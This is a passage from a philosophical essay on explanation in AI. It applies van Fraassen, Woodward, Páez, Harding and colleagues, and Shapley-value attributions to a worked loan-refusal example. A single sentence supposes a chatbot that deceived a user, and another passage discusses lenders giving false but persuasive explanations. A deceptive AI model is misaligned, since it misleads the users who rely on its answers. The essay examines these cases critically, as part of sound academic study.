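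Kitcher and Salmon argue that van Fraassen must either accept an "anything goes" theory of explanation or add limits that will force him to admit that theories have an objective virtue besides fitting the phenomena.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen already limits which factors can be relevant. Following the philosopher Alan Richardson, they cite his statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and context then determines which of those are relevant. Since astrology is not accepted science, van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy before anyone tried to answer it. Cani thinks the same restriction excludes artificial relations like the one about Paris.

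This defeats the charge that van Fraassen has to accept the astrologer's explanation today, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. The restriction comes from a remark in his text, not from his definition, and it depends entirely on what people accept. Cani grants that in a community with an accepted astrological theory, astral influence would be a perfectly good relevance relation. In that community, "because of the planets" would be a true answer, because its truth requires only that Kennedy died that day and no other, and that the planets were where they were. It could be true even if the planets influenced nothing. Hempel and Oppenheim would say that these people had accepted an explanation that was never correct.

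Lloyd and Anderson answer that nobody can do better. Kitcher and Salmon themselves appeal to twentieth-century science when they reject astrology, and we can find out which relations are objective only through our best theories. That is true, but it concerns how we find out, so it doesn't follow that being relevant is just a matter of being accepted.

The restriction is also weakest where there is little accepted theory. Physicists have long used theory to work out what can affect a planet's path, but no comparable theory lists the facts that matter to a neural network's output. A company could define relevance as whatever its explanation software reports, which would make all its explanations relevant by definition.

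Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, turn van Fraassen's openness into a design method. The user specifies the relevance relation, and an engineer builds a program that gives answers of that kind. For example, a chemist might want to know which part of a molecule led a network to classify it as it did. Naik and Turán admit that this defers the problem. Their method is a sensible way to find out what form of answer the chemist wants, but asking for a part of the molecule doesn't make the network's output depend on one.

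### Three proposals for a limit

James Woodward proposed in 2003 that an explanation has to show how the outcome would have been different if conditions had been different. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, we need to state the actual value of some factor X and a generalisation that relates X to Y. Both statements must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give y for the actual value of X, and correctly give a different value of Y for at least one intervention that changes X.

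An intervention on X is a change that sets X regardless of what normally determines it, affects Y only through X, and is independent of the other causes of Y. A clerk who lowers the debt in the applicant's file and raises her income at the same time has not intervened on her debt alone.

Her debt passes Woodward's test. If we lower it from 4 to 2 and leave the rest of the file alone, her score rises from −4 to 2 and she gets the loan. The day of the week fails the test, and so does the fact that Paris is the capital of France, since changing either would leave her score the same. The test also distinguishes cause from effect, as in the example of the flagpole and its shadow. If someone overwrites her score with a 2, the decision changes but the debt in her file is still 4, so the score helps to explain the decision but not the debt.

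Mechanistic accounts explain how the result came about. Salmon's 1984 version explains an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where they interacted. Later philosophers, the new mechanists, describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce the phenomenon. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, starting when messenger RNA binds to a ribosome and ending when the ribosome releases the finished protein. They stop at a level of detail that their field treats as basic.

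Tracing a process does not by itself show which parts of it matter. *Discussion* (1995), a paper on Salmon's theory, argues that his network of processes and interactions is not enough to determine what is relevant. Suppose the lender's program adds the applicant's age to a running total and subtracts it again a few lines later. An accurate account of the process would include both steps, even though changing her age would never change her score. A mechanistic account therefore also needs something like Woodward's test, and the philosopher Carl Craver's version includes such a test.

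Bradford Skow proposed in 2016 that the reasons why something is so are always its causes or its grounds. A ground makes something the case without causing it, as a vote of 60 to 40 makes it the case that a motion has passed. Skow also sorts reasons into levels. If you strike a match and it lights, the striking is a reason why it lit. The laws of physics are reasons why the striking was a reason, which puts them one level up. The oxygen in the air belongs on both levels.

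In the loan case, the applicant's debt is a reason why the lender refused her, and the rule that each unit of debt subtracts three points is a reason why her debt counted against her. Like the oxygen, the rule may also help to explain the refusal directly. By Woodward's test it does, because if each unit had subtracted only one point, she would have scored 6 + 2 − 4 = 4 and got the loan. The philosopher Insa Lawler accepts Skow's levels but thinks that a proper answer to a why-question includes higher-level reasons too. Either way, the distinction is useful to the lender, because an applicant who is told "Because of your debt" and asks "Why?" again may be asking for a higher-level reason.

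All three proposals exclude Paris and the planets, but they still leave far too many answers, because the applicant's birth is also a cause of her refusal. Which answer is right therefore still depends on context, as van Fraassen said, but the candidates are now limited to things that really made a difference.

### Five kinds of reason for one output

Applied to a model, the kinds of reason that people most often want fall into five groups:

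| What the answer cites | An answer for the refused applicant | Who is likely to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Your debt was 4. With a debt of 2 you would have got the loan. | The applicant |
| Internal mechanism | The program multiplied your debt by 3, took the result off your other points, and compared the total with 0. | An engineer looking for a fault |
| Training history | Past borrowers with large debts often failed to repay, so training gave debt a large negative weight. | A developer or auditor checking for bias |
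| Design purpose | We built the system to reduce our losses from bad debt. | A buyer or regulator |
| Justification | Someone with your income can't safely repay this loan, and we have a duty not to lend in such cases. | A court or appeals panel |

Each answer needs its own evidence. For an answer about input features, a tester changes one figure, holds the others fixed and runs the model again. This test requires no access to the model's internals. However, it only shows how the model responds to a changed file, not what would happen if the applicant changed her circumstances. If she halved her debt by selling a shop that brought in most of her income, her income might fall from 3 to 1. Her score would then be 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, and she would still be refused.

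No amount of such testing establishes the internal mechanism, because a program that looked up every possible applicant in a table could give the same decisions as the formula. To tell them apart, someone has to open the program, change one of the supposed steps, and check whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

The evidence for an explanation that cites training history is a record of the data and the training procedure and, ideally, a second model trained on different data. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced this to training data that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably when developers made the data more representative. This is good evidence for the explanation because developers changed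 the supposed cause and the effect changed too.

If we ask why the weight on debt is so large, a reasonable answer is that smaller weights predicted past defaults less well. This seems to explain the weight's size by its effects, but the causes still came first, because the errors of earlier versions of the model led the training procedure to adjust the weight in later ones.

Evidence of design purpose comes from planning documents, contracts and the people who made the decisions. It explains little about the details of a trained model, because developers choose what the training rewards and usually don't choose individual weights. It also covers only the developers' purposes. The user who asked why a chatbot deceived her wants to know whether the chatbot was trying to do something, and she can't learn that from a statement of what the company intended.

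A justification needs a standard as well as facts. The lender has to show both that the applicant probably couldn't repay and that this is an acceptable ground for refusing her. A correct causal answer may do neither. "Because of your postcode" could correctly explain the model's output and still be an indefensible reason for refusing someone. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan compares giving such an answer to describing how your neurons are firing when someone asks why you said something.

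The three proposed limits don't fit justification well. Pekka Väyrynen raised this objection to Skow, using the question of why I ought to clear the snow from my neighbour's pavement. My ability to clear it allows other facts, such as my neighbour's bad back, to be reasons why I ought to. But my ability may not itself be a reason why I ought to, or a reason why the bad back is one. Similarly, the lender's legal freedom to turn people down allows the applicant's debt to justify the refusal, but it would be odd to give that freedom as the reason for refusing her.

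### Yao's taxonomy

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, divides requests for explanation differently. One distinction is between a model's workings and its social setting, and the other is between a particular case and a general pattern:

| | Particular case | General pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The model's workings | Diagnostic: what in the model produced this output? | Expectation: how does the model tend to behave? |
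| The social setting | Explication: can this person understand the output? | Role: is it right to use the model for this job? |

Yao builds on Woodward and Craver, and holds that each kind of explanation helps us intervene in a different place. Someone who wants a different output should look for a diagnostic explanation, while someone who wants the model to play a more acceptable part in an organisation should look for a role explanation, which might lead them to add human reviewers. Feature attributions are diagnostic, and Yao compares them to a flight recorder, which investigators need after a crash but can't use to find out whether the airline trained its pilots properly.

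The taxonomy helps show what an explanation leaves out. A bank that provides only feature attributions, for example, has covered one of the four categories. But the diagnostic category includes both input features and internal mechanisms, which need different tests, and training history has no clear place. Explication concerns whether the listener can follow an answer. Answers about training, purpose or inputs can all be clear or baffling, so explication is not a separate kind of reason. Yao partly recognises this by requiring an explication to match what the model's mechanism did.

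The idea of intervention also fits role explanations poorly. Adding a human reviewer may change how a bank uses its model, but it doesn't show that the bank was right to use the model.

### Do the existing accounts fit neural networks?

Philosophers developed most of these accounts to explain planets, gases and cells. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that they apply to neural networks without modification. Its example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In testing, the network chose the same category as the experts 77% of the time.

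A explanation of one of an image-classifying network's outputs in Hempel's way lists the numbers that encode the image, the network's structure and weights, and the rule that it outputs the most probable category. The classification follows from these by deduction. Hempel's statistical model explains the network's accuracy by its training. An explanation in Salmon's terms follows signals from node to node, and a new mechanist explanation describes the layers and what they do.

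Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity, including the size of a network, makes explanations harder to understand but never stops them from being explanations. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism, and a conclusion still follows if we replace a premise with several more detailed ones that imply it.

I think that conclusion is right, but it shows only that adding detail can't turn an explanation into something else. It doesn't show that the deduction was an explanation to begin with, since the deduction of the applicant's debt from her score would also hold however much detail was added. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that Woodward's theory may handle irrelevance better. They set it aside because he wants explanations to be deeper and more satisfying, which they consider a matter of quality. They could have adopted his minimal test without that further demand.

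Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that none of the four accounts fits, and that the field should aim for understanding instead. Several of his arguments concern the attempt to use Hempel:

- A list of weights is a set of statements about one particular object, while Hempel required laws to be general.
- Many different settings of the weights would make equally good networks, and nobody has direct access to the hidden layers. So nobody can verify which setting produced an output, or whether an explanation that cites the weights is true.
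- The same inputs are not guaranteed to give the same prediction, so there are no deterministic laws linking them.

The argument about generality has some force, because the network's function covers images that nobody has shown it and so is more than a summary of past cases. But the function describes a single artefact, as the lender's formula does, and Hempel wanted laws that don't mention particular things. This counts against calling the function a law. Woodward's account is unaffected, because it requires only a generalisation that holds when we change the inputs.

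The argument about verification wrongly combines two problems. Training data rarely determine a single setting of the weights, but the developer, like anyone else with access to the file that stores the weights, can read them directly instead of inferring them from the data. Páez's worry applies to outsiders who can only send queries to the model, and for them it is serious.

An ordinary classifier with fixed weights is deterministic, in that it gives the same label each time it processes the same image, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Páez rejects the statistical account for this reason, writing that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". Chatbots often choose their words partly at random, but a developer can record the random numbers and reproduce the reply.

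Páez objects to the causal accounts. He argues that a network is a piece of mathematics whose nodes pass numbers to one another, and that talk of signals and mechanisms is only an analogy. The hardware has real electrical processes, but he thinks we couldn't match them to the calculations in the hidden layers. That seems too pessimistic, since engineers build chips so that particular physical states stand for particular numbers. Researchers who look for mechanisms in networks also don't usually start from the electronics. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how they borrow strategies of discovery from the life sciences to work out a system's functional organisation.

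Buijsman agrees with Páez that a model is a mathematical object but draws a different conclusion. He had earlier applied Woodward's causal theory to AI, and he now keeps the theory without requiring that explanations cite causes. For him, it is enough that the output depends on the input, meaning that a different input could have given a different output. Such claims are puzzling in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could only have been 4, whereas we can run a model on another input. Even Páez considers this kind of approach more natural for AI than the four he rejects, although he thinks it has its own problems.

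Without causes, however, the flagpole problem returns. If only the applicant's debt can vary, setting it to 8/3 is the smallest change that would get her the loan. So we can reason from the decision back to the debt as easily as from the debt to the decision. To solve this, Buijsman appeals to the fixed order in which a program runs. The lender's program must read the debt before it calculates the score, and nothing it does to the score afterwards can alter the debt it read.

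This works, but the order comes from the physical runs of the program, which are causal. So whether causes belong in the explanation depends on what someone is asking about. "Why does the formula give −4 for these figures?" is a question about mathematics, while "Why did the lender's computer print a refusal on Tuesday?" is about an event, which a faulty memory chip might have caused by changing a digit. Buijsman allows for this by assuming that the hardware and code work properly, but an applicant who suspects a mistake is asking whether that assumption is true.

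Some answers don't depend on the order of execution at all. Buijsman's example is a theorem about three measures of fairness between groups. In lending, they would require a model to approve the same share of each group, the same share of each group's good borrowers, and the same share of its bad ones. Let b be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the model approves, and f the share of the others whom it approves. Then:

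share of the group approved = f + b × (t − f)

Suppose t is 90% and f is 20% in both groups, but 80% of one group would repay and only 50% of the other. The model approves 76% of the first group and 55% of the second. When b differs between the groups, the two approval rates can be equal only if t equals f, and such a model is no better than a lottery at telling good borrowers from bad. If a regulator asks why the lender doesn't satisfy all three measures, this arithmetic is the answer, whatever the model's inputs, weights or training history.

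## What makes an answer good

Even if the lender works out which question our applicant is asking and what kind of reason she wants, it can still give her a bad answer. The answer might be incorrect. It might be correct but not suit her, because she already knows it or can't follow it. Or it might leave her dissatisfied.

An explanation can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. If the lender blames the applicant's credit history, even though it raised her score, she may be content because she can't check it. If the lender sends her the formula and her three figures, the explanation is correct and she may follow every step, but she may still resent it because she wanted the loan.

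Which explanation suits someone depends partly on why she needs one. Grimm (2008), in *Explanatory Inquiry and the Need for Explanation*, distinguishes a practical need from an epistemic one. A leaking roof needs explaining for its owner but not for a stranger, who has no stake in it. But people also want to understand things that make no practical difference to them. Grimm argues that a fact needs explaining for someone when she thinks things could have been otherwise, and that she meets the need by finding out what the difference between the fact and that alternative depends on. He argues against the common view that surprise creates the epistemic need, using the example of a bicycle wheel that squeaks on every ride, whose owner expects the noise and still wonders about it.

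If this is right, a false answer can make the curiosity go away without meeting the need. Grimm quotes Hempel's remark that when people lack reliable knowledge, "myths are often invoked to fill the gap".

### Van Fraassen's tests

In van Fraassen's theory, a statement only has to be of the right kind to count as a direct answer. He evaluates how good the answer is separately, by asking how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over the foils, and how it compares with other answers. He warns that he has less confidence in this part of the theory.

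The test of probability is straightforward. People judge an answer against what they already accept, and they reject it outright if it contradicts that.

Everybody in the conversation already knows that the lender refused the applicant, so the refusal has a probability of 1 whatever the answer adds. To test whether an answer favours the refusal over its foils, we therefore have to set that knowledge aside, keep our general theories and any facts that don't imply the refusal, and see how the answer changes the probabilities. An answer scores highest if, together with this background, it implies the topic and rules out every foil. Van Fraassen admits that neither he nor his rivals can say much about which part of the background to keep.

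An answer that falls short of this can still do well by shifting the probabilities in favour of the topic, even while making the topic less probable. Van Fraassen shows this with an abstract example that has 1,000 alternatives, and a prize competition with 1,000 entrants fits his numbers. The judges nearly always choose one of ten finalists, including Ann. She wins, and somebody asks why she won rather than any of the others. The answer is that the organisers held a raffle this year, in which Ann had 99 tickets and everyone else had one.

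| | Chance of winning before the answer | Chance after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Each of the other nine finalists | 9.9% | 0.09% |
| Each of the other 990 entrants | 0.001% | 0.09% |

Ann's chance has gone down slightly. But before the answer she was level with nine other people, and now she is about 99 times as likely to win as anybody else, so the answer does help to explain why she won rather than one of them. (The reprint of van Fraassen's chapter gives each foil a probability of 10/999,000 after the answer, which makes the total only 0.1. With 910/999,000, the figure behind the table, the total is 1. The topic stands out either way.)

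Some answers that lower the probability of the topic are bad. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gives the example of a plant that is still alive after someone sprayed it with defoliant. "Because someone sprayed it with defoliant" is a terrible answer to the question of why the plant is alive, because it favours the foil that the plant is dead.

Van Fraassen measures how much an answer favours the topic by whether it raises the topic's lowest odds against any foil and reduces the number of foils that share those lowest odds. In his own example, the lowest odds rise from even to about 99 to 1, but the number of foils at the lowest odds also rises, from 9 to 999. Presumably the odds matter more, but he gives no formula for weighing the two.

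An answer can also favour the topic even when the overall figures don't show it. In another of Cartwright's examples, smokers are no more likely than anyone else to have heart disease, but only because they exercise more. Among people who exercise, 1 in 6 smokers has heart disease, compared with 1 in 8 exercisers overall. Among people who don't exercise, every smoker has it, compared with 3 in 4 non-exercisers overall. If we ask why Tom has heart disease, van Fraassen counts "Because he smokes" as favouring the topic, since it does so whether or not Tom exercises.

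The comparison with other answers brings in screening off. One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, the second makes no difference to the probability of the topic:

P(topic | first and second) = P(topic | first)

Suppose that Janet applies to study history at a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men, and is rejected. "Because she applied in history" is a better answer than "because she is a woman" if the history department admits 20% of applicants of either sex and physics admits 60%. Say that 100 women and 100 men apply, and that 80 of the women but only 20 of the men choose history. The university then admits 28% of the women and 52% of the men. Knowing that Janet is a woman raises the probability of rejection from 60% to 72%. Knowing that she applied in history raises it to 80%, and her sex then makes no further difference.

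This test works less well for the refused loan. If we know that the applicant's score was −4, the refusal is certain, and knowing her debt adds nothing. If we know only that her debt was 4, the refusal isn't certain, since her sister had the same debt and got a loan. The score therefore screens off the debt, and the test ranks "Because your score was below 0" above "Because your debt was 4", even though the answer about debt gives her more information she can use. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, object that the test always ranks later steps in a causal chain above earlier ones, whereas some experiments have found that people prefer the earlier ones.

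Van Fraassen has a partial defence. A fact that screens off an answer counts against it only if that fact also answers the question. If the applicant wants to know which facts about her own finances mattered, her score isn't one of them. But then the relevance relation determines whether her score can count against an answer before the screening-off test is applied.

### Choosing an answer for a listener

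Van Fraassen doubted that combining his tests into a single number was worthwhile. Harding and colleagues do propose a single number, but they base it on what the answer does for the person who hears it. In one of their examples, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she has just been in Rome. This is a good answer if Bob can infer, for example, that it was sunny and she spent time outdoors. But if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, he will be as puzzled as before.

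Their model of such a conversation has five steps:

1. The listener knows the fact he is asking about. He has in mind several situations that could have produced it, each with a probability.
2. When he hears "because A", he discards every situation in which A was not a cause of the fact, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.
3. He then takes the action with the highest expected reward, or something close to it.
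4. The speaker knows the actual situation and can predict how each answer would affect his choice. She picks the answer that would serve him best, after subtracting the effort of saying and understanding it.
5. The listener realises that she has done this. He asks himself in which situations she would have chosen this answer over the others, and revises his probabilities again.

The goodness of an answer *m* in the actual situation *w* is then

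Goodness(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) × R(a, w) − Σₐ π₀(a) × R(a, w)

where R(a, w) is the reward for taking action *a* in that situation, π(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes it after hearing the answer, and π₀(a) is the probability that he takes it without any answer. In words, an answer is good to the extent that the listener can expect to do better with it than without it.

For instance, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows his lateness is one cause. He also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that this is another. He has to decide whether to apologise only for being late or for both. The right apology is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to mention only one cause.

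If Bob took her words literally, his expected rewards would be:

| Alice's answer | If Charlie minds only the lateness | If Charlie minds both |
|---|---|---|
| "Because you were late" | 0 | 0 |
| "Because you forgot the birthday" | −1 | 1 |

The first row is 0 because Bob already knew about the lateness, so he would still be guessing. Alice will therefore mention the birthday if Charlie minds both, and the lateness if Charlie minds only that. Bob can work this out, so when she says "Because you were late", he concludes that the birthday doesn't matter, makes the right apology and gets 1. Without her answer he would have been guessing, with an expected reward of 0. The goodness of her answer is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, even though she gave a cause he already knew about.

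Harding and colleagues also use their model to reinterpret the fatal crash that van Fraassen cited to show that people want different kinds of reason. In the example, originally from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, a doctor, a barrister, a carriage-builder and a civic planner each name a different cause of the death. For Harding and colleagues, all four cite parts of a single network of causes, and which part to cite depends on the listener. If the doctor saw the crash and a court asks her whether the driver was distracted, she shouldn't talk about the haemorrhage. Unlike van Fraassen, they require every answer to cite a cause, which excludes the planets and the capital of France. They add that the same mathematics could handle other kinds of dependence. But an applicant who wants a justification for being refused needs more than information about what the decision depended on.

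Often the speaker can't tell what decision the listener faces. Harding and colleagues suggest that she then imagine him playing a game in which he picks one factor to change and scores if the change alters the outcome, and that she mention the factor that would score more often. Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought, in a region where 10% of houses are thatched and there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference 60% of the time and changing the weather only 10% of the time, so she should mention the roof. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, which is 40% of the time, while changing the weather makes a difference for the 90% of houses without thatch, so she should mention the drought.

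In a series of experiments since 2015, psychologists have found that people tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs several causes together, and the usual one when any of them would be enough. Listeners can also infer from the cause a speaker cites whether the outcome needed the causes together.

The match is only modest evidence for the model, because Harding and colleagues were explaining results they already knew and ran no new experiment. They also take the findings as evidence against van Fraassen's preference for probable answers. That seems unfair to him, because if everyone knows that the roof was thatched and that there was a drought, both statements have a probability of 1, and we can't use his test of probability to choose between them.

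The model rests on two assumptions that matter for AI. The first is that the speaker is perfectly cooperative, which a lender worried about complaints may not be. The second is that the listener already has every relevant factor in mind and is unsure only about how the factors are connected and which were present. The second assumption excludes anyone in Bromberger's b-predicament, such as an applicant whom a neural network rejected because of a spending pattern that nobody has a word for. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce something new, but leave such explanations for later work.

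The speaker also has to know a good deal about her listener, more than she can infer from his job title. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations, or even that they needed better ones than they were getting. Nearly all had worked in more than one role, and people in the same group could need different things. Some had to explain the system to somebody else, so they needed answers that other people could follow too. The interviewees also needed to know how a system fails and misleads people as much as how it works. They were mid-career and senior people with postgraduate degrees, so we can infer little from the results about loan applicants.

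### Understanding as the test

Páez wants the field to test whether people understand, and to stop asking what an explanation is. In an example he takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student who says that the planet is warming because of carbon dioxide has given the right answer. But she doesn't understand the warming unless she also grasps how the gas causes it, which requires some model of the climate.

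We test whether the loan applicant understands the lender's model by giving her a task. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, whose work Páez builds on, would ask her what would have happened if things had been different and check her answer. Páez also accepts other signs of understanding, such as being able to fix a system, improve it, make money from it or game it. What counts as success depends on the setting. The applicant might show that she understands the model by predicting which of her relatives would get a loan.

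This is a better measure than asking people how well they understand, and it allows many kinds of explanation as long as they work. But Páez also drops the requirement that an explanation be true. Engineers often explain a complicated model with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it, such as a short decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a surrogate can't match the original perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. Páez concludes that surrogates are never strictly true and only need to be "true enough" for the user's purpose.

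The trouble is that a useful falsehood could pass the test. Suppose the lender tells people that it refuses anyone whose debt is higher than their income. This isn't the lender's rule, but it gives the right result for everyone so far:

| | Income | Debt | False rule | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3 | 4 | refuse | refuse |
| Brother | 3 | 2 | approve | approve |
| Sister | 6 | 4 | approve | approve |
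| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | refuse | refuse |

The applicant learns the rule, predicts all four decisions correctly, and pays her debt down to 3 so that it no longer exceeds her income. She applies again, and the lender turns her down, because her score is 6 + 2 − 9 = −1.

Defenders of the test can reply that the rule did eventually fail it. For Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who do require truth, the applicant's wrong prediction shows that she hadn't fully understood. If testers ask more varied what-if questions, fewer falsehoods will pass. Páez doesn't give this reply, because he thinks many what-if statements are impossible to check. But anyone with access to the lender's model can check what it does with a debt of 3 by running it, though he may be right about the history of the climate.

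A lender can give a simple and true explanation without stating the whole formula. It could say, "Our decisions usually follow this rule, but we sometimes refuse people whose debt is no higher than their income."

Still, a falsehood might survive every question a particular user will ever need to ask. This problem is worse for the communication-first account, because its formula scores an answer only by what the listener does next. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off, and Bob thinks burnt toast, steam from the shower and an electrical fire in the kitchen are equally likely causes. Staying indoors is worth 1 to him if the cause is harmless and −10 if there is a fire, and going out into the rain is worth 0. The cause is the toast, but Alice only has time to shout "It's the kitchen!" or "It's the shower!".

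If Alice tells the truth, Bob can't rule out the fire, so he goes outside and gets 0, as he would have without an answer. If she blames the shower, he stays in and gets 1. The formula therefore gives the true answer a goodness of 0 and the false one a goodness of 1. A real person would probably believe her, but the ideal listener in the model would not be fooled, because he would realise that Alice says "the shower" for burnt toast as well.

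We can repair the account by letting the speaker choose only among true answers. But then correctness is a separate condition that an answer must meet before we consider its usefulness.

The same condition is necessary if we judge explanation methods as means to an end. On that approach, a designer first decides what to explain, to whom and for what goal, and then picks a method that serves the goal. So no single method is best, even for one person. If the applicant wants to contest the decision, a list of the figures the lender used may be enough, since she may spot a mistake in it. If she wants a loan next year, she needs to know what she could change and how the change would affect her other figures. But if the goal is to make customers trust the lender, a false explanation could be the most effective.

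Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, call it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits users can't understand, and worse to design the description to hide undesirable features of the system. They recommend that systems offer a range of explanations, from easy to follow to more complete. In their sense, a more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, which is close to what Kuorikoski and Ylikoski test for.

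### When nobody can ask "why?" again

Gilpin and colleagues also propose that someone has answered a why-question "when you can no longer keep asking why". They give no argument for this test beyond calling it natural, and it is unclear what would stop people from asking.

An answer can be satisfactory even if it leaves further why-questions open, as almost every answer does. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debt. She can ask why debt counts for so much, then why past borrowers with large debts failed to repay, and so on into economics and psychology. Yet "Because of your debt" may have fully answered her original question. Shaheen argued this about the child who responds to every "because" with another "why?", saying that each follow-up is a new question with a new topic.

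Calling an explanation satisfactory whenever the asker has no more questions sets too low a standard. Someone who is wrongly certain that a kettle hums because its metal stretches has stopped asking, and so has an applicant who believes a false letter. People also stop because they are tired, intimidated or out of ideas. Sometimes, as with John's paresis, there is no further explanation to find because the difference is a matter of chance.

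Just before proposing the test, Gilpin and colleagues cite Bromberger's collected essays for the idea that a good explanation depends on the question. But Bromberger's definition of a correct answer doesn't support the test. By that definition, "Because *cheval* ends in *al*" correctly answers why the plural is *chevaux*, yet a student can still ask why French nouns in *al* form their plurals that way. His conditions for explaining something to someone don't require the listener to run out of questions either.

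A narrower test is more promising: whether the same "why?" remains, with the same topic, foils and kind of reason, rather than whether any "why?" does. If Bob knows that it rained in Rome all week, Alice's answer leaves his question about her tan open. But when the applicant moves on from asking about her debt to asking about the lender's policy, her first question may be closed. The test is useful in conversation because it reveals answers that missed the point, but it can't detect a false answer that the asker believes.

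### Satisfaction and performance

The easiest way to evaluate explanations is to ask people how much they like them. But the researcher Bernease Herman, cited by Gilpin and colleagues, warns that people's judgements are strongly biased towards simple descriptions, so developers who rely on these judgements may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

Ratings also don't distinguish an inaccurate explanation from an accurate explanation of a system that decides in an unreasonable way, since both can sound unreasonable. If a lender's model turns people down because of their postcode, an accurate explanation will probably get worse ratings than a false one about debt, even though the false one hides the fault that an auditor would want to find.

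Tests of performance avoid this problem, and their results are often less favourable to explanation methods. Páez describes a 2021 experiment in which Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested how well people understood a system that gave advice. Participants had to identify the factor that had decided a piece of advice and predict the advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped them identify the factor but not predict new advice. Counterfactual explanations helped with neither task, compared with no explanation.

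In a 2020 study of image classifiers, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps of the important parts of a picture helped people very little in predicting the classifier's output for new pictures. A 2021 survey cited by Páez found that, of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 (31%) included a study with users.

Other results are more encouraging. Hoffman and colleagues review experiments in which explanations improved people's performance on a simple task with AI support, or helped them check the AI's recommendations. They note that explanations can be especially helpful when the AI is wrong, but also cite evidence that explanations can make people less confident in their final decision. Lower confidence can be appropriate, since a user who discovers that a system is unreliable should be less confident in its recommendations.

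To find out how closely satisfaction matches understanding, an experimenter has to measure both in the same people and include some explanations she knows to be false. She could give half of a group the lender's real formula and the other half the false rule that compares debt with income. Everyone would rate their satisfaction and then predict the decisions for some new applicants, including one with an income of 3, a credit history of 2 and a debt of 3. People who applied the false rule correctly would get that applicant wrong. The group with the false rule might well be more satisfied, because that rule is easier to remember.

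## Feature attributions and counterfactuals as answers

An experimenter who compares the lender's formula with a false rule knows in advance which explanation is correct. Explanation methods are harder to compare, because two of them can give the applicant different reasons for the same refusal and both be right. Every method has settings, such as the case it compares the applicant with, and these determine which question its output answers.

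### Shapley values and baselines

Many feature attribution methods, including the popular SHAP, use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its output for a baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, build the calculation out of hybrid cases. Let x be the applicant, r the baseline and f the model. For any set S of features, the hybrid has the applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest, and

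v(S) = f(hybrid) − f(r)

If there are M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/M) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of those sets that are the same size as S. Equivalently, suppose we start from the baseline and switch its features to the applicant's values one at a time. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when we switch i, taken over every possible order of switching. The values for all the features add up to f(x) − f(r).

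This becomes much simpler when the model is linear, as the lender's formula is. Switching feature i then changes the output by the same amount whatever we have already switched, so there is nothing to average:

φᵢ = weight × (input − baseline)

Integrated Gradients, another common method, adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For a linear model, it gives the same result.

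Our applicant has an income of 3, a credit history of 2 and a debt of 4, and she scored −4. Suppose that the average applicant's figures are 4, 6 and 4. We can compare her with this average applicant, or with her brother, who got a loan:

| Baseline | Figures | Score | Income | Credit history | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 4, 6, 4 | 2 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 | 1 × (2 − 6) = −4 | −3 × (4 − 4) = 0 |
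| Brother | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 × (3 − 3) = 0 | 1 × (2 − 2) = 0 | −3 × (4 − 2) = −6 |

Both baselines score 2, so the gap to explain is −6 in each case. When the baseline is the average applicant, her credit history accounts for most of the gap and her debt for none. When the baseline is her brother, her debt accounts for all of it. Both attributions are correct, but they answer different questions because they have different foils. The first answers "Why did I score lower than the average applicant?" and the second answers "Why did I score lower than my brother?" Dividing her score into +6 for income, +2 for credit history and −12 for debt answers a third question, since it compares her with somebody who has no income, credit history or debt.

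The attributions also depend on which output we explain. Suppose we apply the Shapley formula to the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) instead of the score, again using the average applicant as the baseline. Giving him her income lowers his score from 2 to 0, which is still enough for a loan. Giving him her credit history leads to a refusal, whether or not he also has her income. So credit history gets the whole −1 and income gets 0, even though her income explains a third of the gap between their scores.

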